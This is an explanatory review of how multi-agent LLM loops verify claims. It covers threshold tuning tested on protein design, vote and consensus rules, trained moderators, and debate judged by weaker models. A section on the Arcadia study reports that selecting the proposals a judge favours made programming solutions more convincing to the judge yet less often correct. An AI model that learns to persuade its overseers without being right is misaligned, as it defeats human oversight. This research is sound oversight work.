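A looser threshold sometimes reduces errors, because the loop may accept a correct proposal before it reaches a misleading wrong one. The standard tuning method assumes that this never happens, but Hegazy and colleagues proved that their version keeps the average within the limit without that assumption.

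### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee holds no matter how the proposer adapts during a run, but only if new runs come from the same process as the past ones. A developer couldn't safely tune the thresholds on chemistry questions and then use them on biology questions, or keep the old thresholds after replacing the proposer with a newer model. Hegazy and colleagues list this requirement as a limitation because data in many real applications changes over time.

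The limit is also an average over runs, and a run that accepts nothing counts as having no errors. If the limit is 10% and the loop accepts a claim in only half of its runs, up to 20% of the accepted claims could be wrong without breaking the guarantee. The 20% is the relevant figure for someone reading an accepted claim, so a developer should report how often the loop accepts anything.

A simulation shows why it helps to compare proposals from the same round. A proposer moved around a plane towards high scores. Over 50 rounds, the scores gradually shifted from favouring the right target to favouring a neighbouring wrong one, so high scores became less reliable. With a limit of 10%, the average share of wrong acceptances was 8.2%. Without the tuning step, the share was far lower because the thresholds were stricter than necessary.

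### The protein-design test

Hegazy and colleagues also tested the method on protein design. The task is to build a protein around a motif, a piece that has to keep its shape. In each of 30 rounds, a generator proposed eight protein backbones. After the first round, four of the eight started from a half-finished version of the previous winner and four were new. A second model wrote eight amino-acid sequences for each backbone, and a fast model called ESMFold predicted how each sequence would fold. The best-scoring design went forward to the next round.

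AlphaFold 3, a slower structure predictor, supplied the ground truth. A design counted as right if AlphaFold 3's predicted structure was close enough to the proposed one, the motif in that prediction was within 0.75 ångströms of its intended shape, and its confidence score was high enough.

Hegazy and colleagues collected 300 runs from each of two generators, RFdiffusion and Proteina. They held out one run at a time and used 199 of the others for the evidence values and 100 for tuning. They tried limits from 5% to 20% and had the loop stop after one, five or ten accepted designs. Loosening the limit raised both the share of wrong designs and the number of designs returned. Asking for ten designs instead of one made little difference to the share of wrong designs. They plot these results but don't state the error rates in the text.

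No laboratory made any of the proteins, so the test measures how often AlphaFold 3 disagreed with designs that ESMFold had favoured. If both predictors make the same mistake about a sequence, the design counts as correct, so the guarantee depends on the accuracy of the check that supplies the labels.

The held-out runs also closely resembled the past ones. All 300 tasks came from ten benchmark problems, each with 30 different combinations of lengths for the surrounding protein. For every held-out run, the other 29 from the same problem were therefore available for evidence and tuning. Holding out a whole problem would be a harder test and closer to using the loop on a new scientific question.

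Labelling the best design from every round took 18,000 AlphaFold 3 evaluations across the two generators. That is practical when a computer model produces the labels. If each label required a laboratory experiment or a specialist's reading of a proof, few teams could afford enough labels to set the thresholds.

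## Who should give the final verdict?

When an exchange stops, its participants may still disagree, so some rule has to turn their answers into one verdict. Developers usually take a vote, but Motger and colleagues concluded from their survey that this choice rests on convention rather than systematic comparison with other rules. In the comparisons below, no rule works best everywhere. A separate judge can help, especially if it checks a criticism from a critic more accurate than itself. It is less clear whether the judge should also see the replies.

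### One split panel, six verdict rules

In an invented example, five agents read the same trial data and judge a claim that is true. Agent A, which proposed the claim, accepts it, as do B and C. Agent D, the critic, rejects it, as does E. The agents then read each other's reasons, and C switches to rejecting the claim.

| Verdict rule | What decides | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Vote on first answers | 3 to 2 for the claim | Accepts the true claim |
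| Vote on last answers | 3 to 2 against it | Rejects the true claim |
| Proposer's last answer | A still accepts | Accepts the true claim |
| Unanimous consensus | The agents still disagree | No verdict |
| Critic's veto | D objects | Rejects the true claim |
| Separate judge | The judge's own reading | Depends on the judge and what it sees |

Using the proposer's last answer as the verdict works here only because A, the proposer, kept its answer. If C had been the proposer, the same rule would have rejected the claim. Giving a critic a veto works well only if the critic rarely raises false alarms, which is why OSVerify has a second component confirm each alleged error before rejecting a proof. A judge who could read C's reasons might notice that nobody had given C a new argument.

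The last vote is more accurate than the first if the debate overturns more wrong majorities than right ones. Suppose 100 panels start with a three-to-two split, and the majority is right in 60 of them. If one member of the majority switches sides in 30% of panels, whether or not the majority is right, the last vote is right in 60 × 0.7 + 40 × 0.3 = 54 panels. To improve on the first vote, the debate would have to overturn wrong majorities at more than 1.5 times the rate of right ones (60/40). Agents often defer to peers for bad reasons, and many of the debates described earlier did not reach this ratio. Developers should therefore keep the first answers so they can compare the two votes on questions with known answers.

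### Voting and consensus on different tasks

*Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) compared four voting rules with three consensus rules. Three copies of Llama 3 with different expert personas discussed each question. Under the voting rules, they talked for three rounds and then voted on their final answers by choosing one, ranking them, dividing points among them or approving any number. Under the consensus rules, each agent said whether it agreed with the previous message, and the discussion ended when more than half, more than 66% or all of them agreed.

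The table shows the average score for each type of rule except approval voting, along with the score of a single model that reasoned step by step. Scores are F1 on SQuAD and accuracy on the other datasets.

| Test | 8B: voting | 8B: consensus | 70B: voting | 70B: consensus | 70B: single answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 51.7% | 54.0% | 73.8% | 72.7% | 75.5% |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 31.1% | 36.0% | 54.6% | 57.2% | 60.8% |
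| GPQA (knowledge) | 29.7% | 31.0% | 44.6% | 45.2% | 45.9% |
| SQuAD 2.0 (reading comprehension) | 56.7% | 43.6% | 69.9% | 56.4% | 68.0% |
| StrategyQA (multi-step reasoning) | 58.6% | 58.4% | 80.5% | 79.5% | 78.2% |
| MuSR (murder mysteries) | 54.8% | 28.4% | 59.6% | 60.9% | 66.8% |

With the 8-billion-parameter model, consensus was 2.8 points ahead of voting on the knowledge tests, and voting was 13.2 points ahead on the reasoning tests. The researchers therefore recommend consensus for knowledge and voting for reasoning. With the 70-billion-parameter model, these leads shrank to 0.7 and 4.4 points. Voting's 26-point lead on MuSR disappeared, because it came from the smaller model failing to follow the prompt under the consensus rules.

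The SQuAD gap remains at both model sizes. With the smaller model, consensus did better on the SQuAD questions that the supplied text doesn't answer, while voting did better on the rest. This may matter for scientific claims that the available evidence can't settle.

Voting rules also took more rounds of discussion than consensus rules, an average of 3.38 compared with 1.42. On four of the six tests, the larger model did better with a single answer than it did on average under either type of rule. Researchers who have one strong model may not need a panel.

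Having agents answer independently first seems to matter more than how their answers are combined. In the standard setup, the first agent wrote a draft and the others often just improved it, so their agreement did not reflect three separate opinions. When every agent had to write its own draft first, the smaller model's accuracy on StrategyQA rose by an average of 3.3 points. When the agents were also limited to seeing each other's solutions from the previous round, without further discussion, it rose by 7.4 points under the voting rules. Voting and consensus differed by 0.2 points on that test.

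In *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations*, Kaesberg (2024) found that approval voting did badly because the agents approved nearly everything. On MMLU, 59% of discussions reached the five-round limit, after which the system uses the first agent's solution if the vote is still tied. A single judge, like voting, worked better than consensus on logic-based tasks.

These results are hard to apply to a scientific claim, which usually depends on both knowledge and reasoning. They also come from short answers, and most hypotheses are longer. A panel could still vote on whether to accept one fixed claim.

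### Legal questions and model size

A study of legal reasoning suggests that the better rule depends on the model. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *L-MAD*, gave three agents an article or two of the Japanese Civil Code and a statement, and asked whether the statement followed. (This is a different Nguyen from the one who tested AI reviewers.) The table shows average accuracy over three years of questions:

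| Model | Vote on three separate answers | Debate, then vote | Debate to consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 90.0% | 85.2% | 88.6% |
| Qwen3-30B | 80.7% | 84.8% | 88.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 83.0% | 89.4% | 87.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.1% | 68.5% | 64.5% |

Consensus beat voting with the two larger models but lost to it with the two smaller ones. The researchers suggest that larger models use the discussion to correct each other, while smaller ones agree too easily. But the test has only 264 questions, so gaps of 2 to 4 points amount to roughly 6 to 11 questions. The pattern also doesn't fit the results of Kaesberg and colleagues, where voting's average lead, excluding MuSR, grew from about 1 point with the smaller Llama to 2.5 points with the larger one.

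For two of the four models, neither kind of debate beat a vote on three separate answers, even though that vote was a weak baseline. It used fewer answers than the debates, and at a temperature of 0.1 its answers probably varied little.

In one case, three agents had to decide whether it follows from Article 357 that someone holding a pledge on land bears its management costs unless the contract provides otherwise. All three correctly answered yes in the first round. One then objected that the article doesn't mention contracts, the other two agreed, and the last vote was wrong. Discussion helped in another case, where a single model missed an exception at the end of Article 102 in all three attempts. An agent in the debate noticed the exception, and the others agreed.

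This test is closer to checking a scientific claim than most in this field, because the agents had to decide whether a statement followed from a text. But the rules were short, the agents received the relevant articles, and about half of the statements were true. A scientist often has to find the relevant evidence first, and far fewer than half of new hypotheses may be right.

### A moderator trained to stop and decide

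Most verdict rules in these experiments are fixed in advance or rely on a model that was only given instructions. *Meta-Moderator* (Hu, Wan and colleagues, 2026) instead used a trained judge, called a moderator. (This is a different Hu from the one who tested when judges' verdicts settle.) Two copies of a small model debated for up to five rounds. After the first answers and after each round, the moderator read the debaters' latest responses and either continued the debate or stopped it and gave a final answer.

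The training rewarded the moderator for stopping when a debater had the right answer, for continuing when neither did, and for giving the right final answer. It used 500 questions each from GSM8K and MMLU and left the debaters unchanged. The researchers then tested stopping and answering separately. In one version, the moderator always answered after three rounds. In two others, it chose when to stop, but a vote gave the final answer in one and an untrained judge gave it in the other.

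The table shows accuracy when every part ran on Llama 3.1 8B. AMC and MATH500 are harder maths tests.

| Method | GSM8K | AMC | MATH500 | StrategyQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer, step by step | 83.4% | 16.9% | 33.6% | 67.4% | 62.6% |
| Debate with majority vote | 79.0% | 25.2% | 27.8% | 66.4% | 61.8% |
| Debate with untrained judge | 80.0% | 25.3% | 33.6% | 63.0% | 62.0% |
| Untrained moderator | 79.8% | 19.3% | 33.8% | 68.8% | 61.6% |
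| Trained answer only | 81.8% | 24.1% | 28.0% | 62.0% | 63.6% |
| Trained stopping, then vote | 79.4% | 24.1% | 29.4% | 66.2% | 62.4% |
| Trained stopping, then untrained judge | 80.4% | 27.7% | 33.6% | 66.8% | 62.2% |
| Trained stopping and answer | 83.8% | 27.7% | 35.8% | 72.0% | 67.2% |

The full moderator had the highest score on every test, though it tied for first on AMC. Neither skill alone did nearly as well. When debates were fixed at three rounds, the trained moderator did worse than the untrained one on MATH500 and StrategyQA. Perhaps it had learned to answer only when a debate looked ready, and the fixed length made it answer at other times. The study doesn't test this explanation.

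Much of the gain came from rejecting fewer right answers. On MMLU, the untrained moderator's debates contained the right answer to 385 of the 500 questions, but the moderator chose a wrong one on 77 of these. The trained moderator's debates contained the right answer less often, on 351 questions, but it missed only 15. Its totals on all five tests also imply that it never gave a right answer that neither debater had already given, so a judge like this can't help when every proposal is wrong.

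Some caution is needed because the debaters had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, and a vote between two debaters can't settle a disagreement. With three debaters, the moderator kept its lead on most tests. On GSM8K, the whole system got only two more questions right than a single step-by-step answer. With Qwen 2.5 7B, the trained moderator was far ahead of an untrained judge on MATH500 (29.4% against 19.0%) but about level with it on GSM8K, AMC and MMLU. Hu and colleagues didn't test whether the same training would have helped a single model answer directly.

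The skill carried over to three tests that weren't used in training, though all three have short answers. Training a moderator for scientific claims would require many past debates about claims now known to be true or false.

### Early experiments with weak judges

A judge is most useful when it can assess claims it could not have produced. Researchers test this by having a weaker model judge stronger ones. They usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which one model argues for an answer unopposed.

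*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes two 2024 studies that differed on how much debate helps. Khan and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy when the debaters could read a passage that the judge could not. The advantage shrinks when the judge can read the passage too, so some of it probably came from debaters quoting useful evidence. Kenton and colleagues extended the tests to maths, code and logic, where the judge could see the whole problem, and found smaller gains.

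Some of these comparisons also made consultancy look worse than necessary by requiring the consultant to defend an assigned answer even if it was wrong. A scientist judging an AI system's claim may lack raw data that only the system can access, or may have everything relevant in the paper.

### What should the judge see?

Elasky and colleagues let the proposer argue for its own answer and let the critic agree or disagree with it. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was right. It saw one of four things:

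- the problem and the answer alone
- the answer and the proposer's further arguments for it (consultancy)
- the answer and the critic's first response
- the full debate, including replies from both sides

The researchers did not use plain accuracy, because most proposed answers were right and a judge that accepted everything would score well. They calculated one F1 score for verdicts of "correct" and another for verdicts of "incorrect", then averaged them. This average is called macro-F1. An invented set of 100 answers, 74 of them right, shows the difference:

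| Judge | Accuracy | F1, "correct" | F1, "incorrect" | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts every answer | 74% | 85% | 0% | 43% |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 60% | 34% | 47% |
| Accepts 64 right answers and rejects 16 wrong ones | 80% | 86% | 62% | 74% |

Macro-F1 separates the last judge from the first much more clearly than accuracy does. But it ranks the coin flip above the judge that accepts everything, although neither can tell correct claims from incorrect ones. So part of a rise in macro-F1 can come from a judge simply accepting fewer claims.

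The next table shows the effect of a full debate compared with consultancy. The last column gives the share of correct verdicts in which the judge checked the answer for itself instead of relying on what the participants said.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 (points) | Judge checked: consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
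| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Grid puzzles | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Grid puzzles | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

Debate helped in the first three pairings and made no significant difference in the other two. In the successful pairings, judges endorsed wrong answers 7.3 to 10.0 points less often but rejected right ones at roughly the same rate, so their judgement had improved and not just become stricter. The size of the gain depended on the judge's prompt, however. With a simpler prompt, the first pairing gained 7.3 points instead of 14.0.

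The researchers found two differences between the pairings where debate helped and those where it didn't. In the three where it helped, the critic was better at classifying answers than the judge was without seeing the criticism. The judge also tested the criticism, for example by working through the critic's counterexample. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge mostly summarised what the critic had said. These differences may explain why debate helped, but with only five pairings, that is still a hypothesis.

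The critic's first response was enough for the judge. In the successful pairings, adding the later replies left 94% to 99% of verdicts unchanged and made no measurable difference to macro-F1. On the code problems, a second consultant did not help as much as a critic, so the gain came from having a critic and not simply from more text.

In these pairings, the judge's macro-F1 was also within 3 points of the critic's. A developer who trusted the critic could let it give the verdict and skip the separate judge. The judge matters when the critic might be careless or have an incentive to mislead. This experiment tested neither case.

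A judge that sees the whole exchange may also become less critical. When Kaesberg and colleagues asked agents whether they wanted to challenge a panel's final answer, the agents did so about 10% less often if they could read the discussion, and 60% less often on StrategyQA. The answers they proposed instead were no better in either case.

For scientific claims, a reasonable starting point is to show the judge the claim, the evidence and one criticism from a fresh critic. But running a counterexample against a program is much easier than checking whether a sample was contaminated. If the judge can't check the criticism, it can only decide whether to believe the critic, as the judges did in the two pairings where debate failed.

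### Are winning proposals more often right?

A system can also use a judge's verdict to select among proposals or train the proposer. The proposer might then learn to persuade the judge without becoming correct more often. Arcadia Alignment tested this by choosing proposals that won debates and checking how many were correct.

For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 criticisms of each solution and 20 replies to each criticism. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, gave the probability that each solution was right. The researchers then calculated what would happen if a proposer drew *n* of its *N* solutions at random, with repeats allowed, and kept the one the judge liked best. If a solution ranks *r*th from the bottom, its chance of selection is

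*(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ*

With ten draws from 50 solutions, the judge's favourite is selected 1 − (49/50)¹⁰, or about 18%, of the time. Increasing the number of draws, *n*, optimises the proposer more strongly for winning, without any training.

When the judge saw only the solution, selection raised accuracy by about 20 points on ARC-AGI-1 grid puzzles, but on programming problems it made solutions more convincing to the judge and less often correct. Adding one criticism prevented the drop in correctness. A reply from the proposer raised accuracy further on the programming problems and puzzles but lowered it on formal proofs in Lean.

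Replies therefore helped in two settings here, whereas they added nothing in the experiments of Elasky and colleagues. One study measures whether the judge's verdict is right, and the other measures whether the solutions the judge favours are right. The critic in the Arcadia study also had less freedom, because it was instructed to attack every solution, including correct ones. A reply may be more useful when many of the objections are false.

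Choosing the most damaging criticism instead of a typical one made almost no difference on average, but it sometimes helped when the critic could find a counterexample. In one programming problem, a random walker starts at the centre of a star with *N* arms of length *M*, and the task is to find the average number of steps it takes to visit every point. A wrong solution used the formula *NM*(*NM* + *N* − 1), which gives 6 for two arms of length one. In one criticism, the critic also calculated 6, and the judge gave the solution a 59% chance of being right. In another, the critic calculated 4, and the judge's estimate fell to zero.

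The correct value is 5. The walker reaches one end in one step and then needs four more on average to reach the other. The second critic correctly rejected the formula, but its own calculation was wrong, and the judge accepted the criticism anyway. A wrong calculation could just as easily have persuaded the judge to reject a correct solution.

The main test used only 28 questions, chosen because Sonnet usually got them wrong. Thirty randomly selected questions gave similar results. Debate helped more than giving the proposer extra thinking on programming and puzzles, but less on Lean proofs. The judge had to answer yes or no immediately, though letting it reason first changed little on the programming problems. A program can check the answers in all three tasks, so the researchers could tell when the judge was being misled. A developer working on new hypotheses would not have that check.

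### When the verdict should be "undecided"

If a loop must accept or reject every claim, its verdict doesn't show whether a claim passed barely or easily. Nguyen and colleagues found that this margin helps predict accuracy. With their mid-sized models, unanimous votes were right about 70% of the time. Split votes, which made up about a quarter of the questions, were right only 48% of the time, about the same as chance because the questions had two possible answers. If the panel had marked those questions undecided and passed them to a lawyer, its accuracy would have been about 70% on the questions it decided, compared with about 65% on all of them.

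The gain can be larger when the judges are better and more independent. In an invented example, 300 of 1,000 claims are right. Five judges each endorse a right claim with probability 0.8 and a wrong one with probability 0.3, independently of each other. The table compares three rules, with rounded figures:

| Accept if | Reject if | Accepted | Wrong claims accepted | Right claims rejected | Undecided |
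|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or more endorse | 2 or fewer endorse | 397 | 114 (29%) | 17 | 0 |
| 4 or 5 endorse | 0 or 1 endorse | 243 | 22 (9%) | 2 | 386 |
| All 5 endorse | None endorse | 100 | 2 (2%) | 0 | 782 |

Compared with a simple majority, the second rule accepts about 92 fewer wrong claims and 61 fewer right ones. It leaves 386 claims undecided, of which 77 are right. Whether that is better depends on what happens to the undecided claims. A specialist who can review them or run another test may still recover most of the 77 right ones. If nobody will look at them again, leaving them undecided has the same effect as rejecting them.

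The harm a mistake does can determine where to set the threshold. Suppose accepting a wrong claim does nine times as much harm as accepting a right one does good, while leaving a claim undecided does neither. Accepting a claim is then worthwhile only if it has more than a 90% chance of being right. Claims with exactly four endorsements fall short of this standard, because only 86% of them are right. The developer should therefore accept only claims that all five judges endorse, even though 91% of all the claims accepted under the second rule are right.

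Developers need to count the third verdict as a separate outcome when they score the loop. PROClaim's scoring did not, which partly hid its judges' bias towards "refute".

Allowing an undecided verdict offers little protection against mistakes that all the judges make. In the legal study, the system consistently failed on 17% to 24% of the questions, mostly because they required legal knowledge that was missing from the supplied text. The agents often agreed on a wrong answer. If just 5% of the wrong claims in the invented example fooled all five judges, the share of unanimously accepted claims that are wrong would rise from 2% to 27%.
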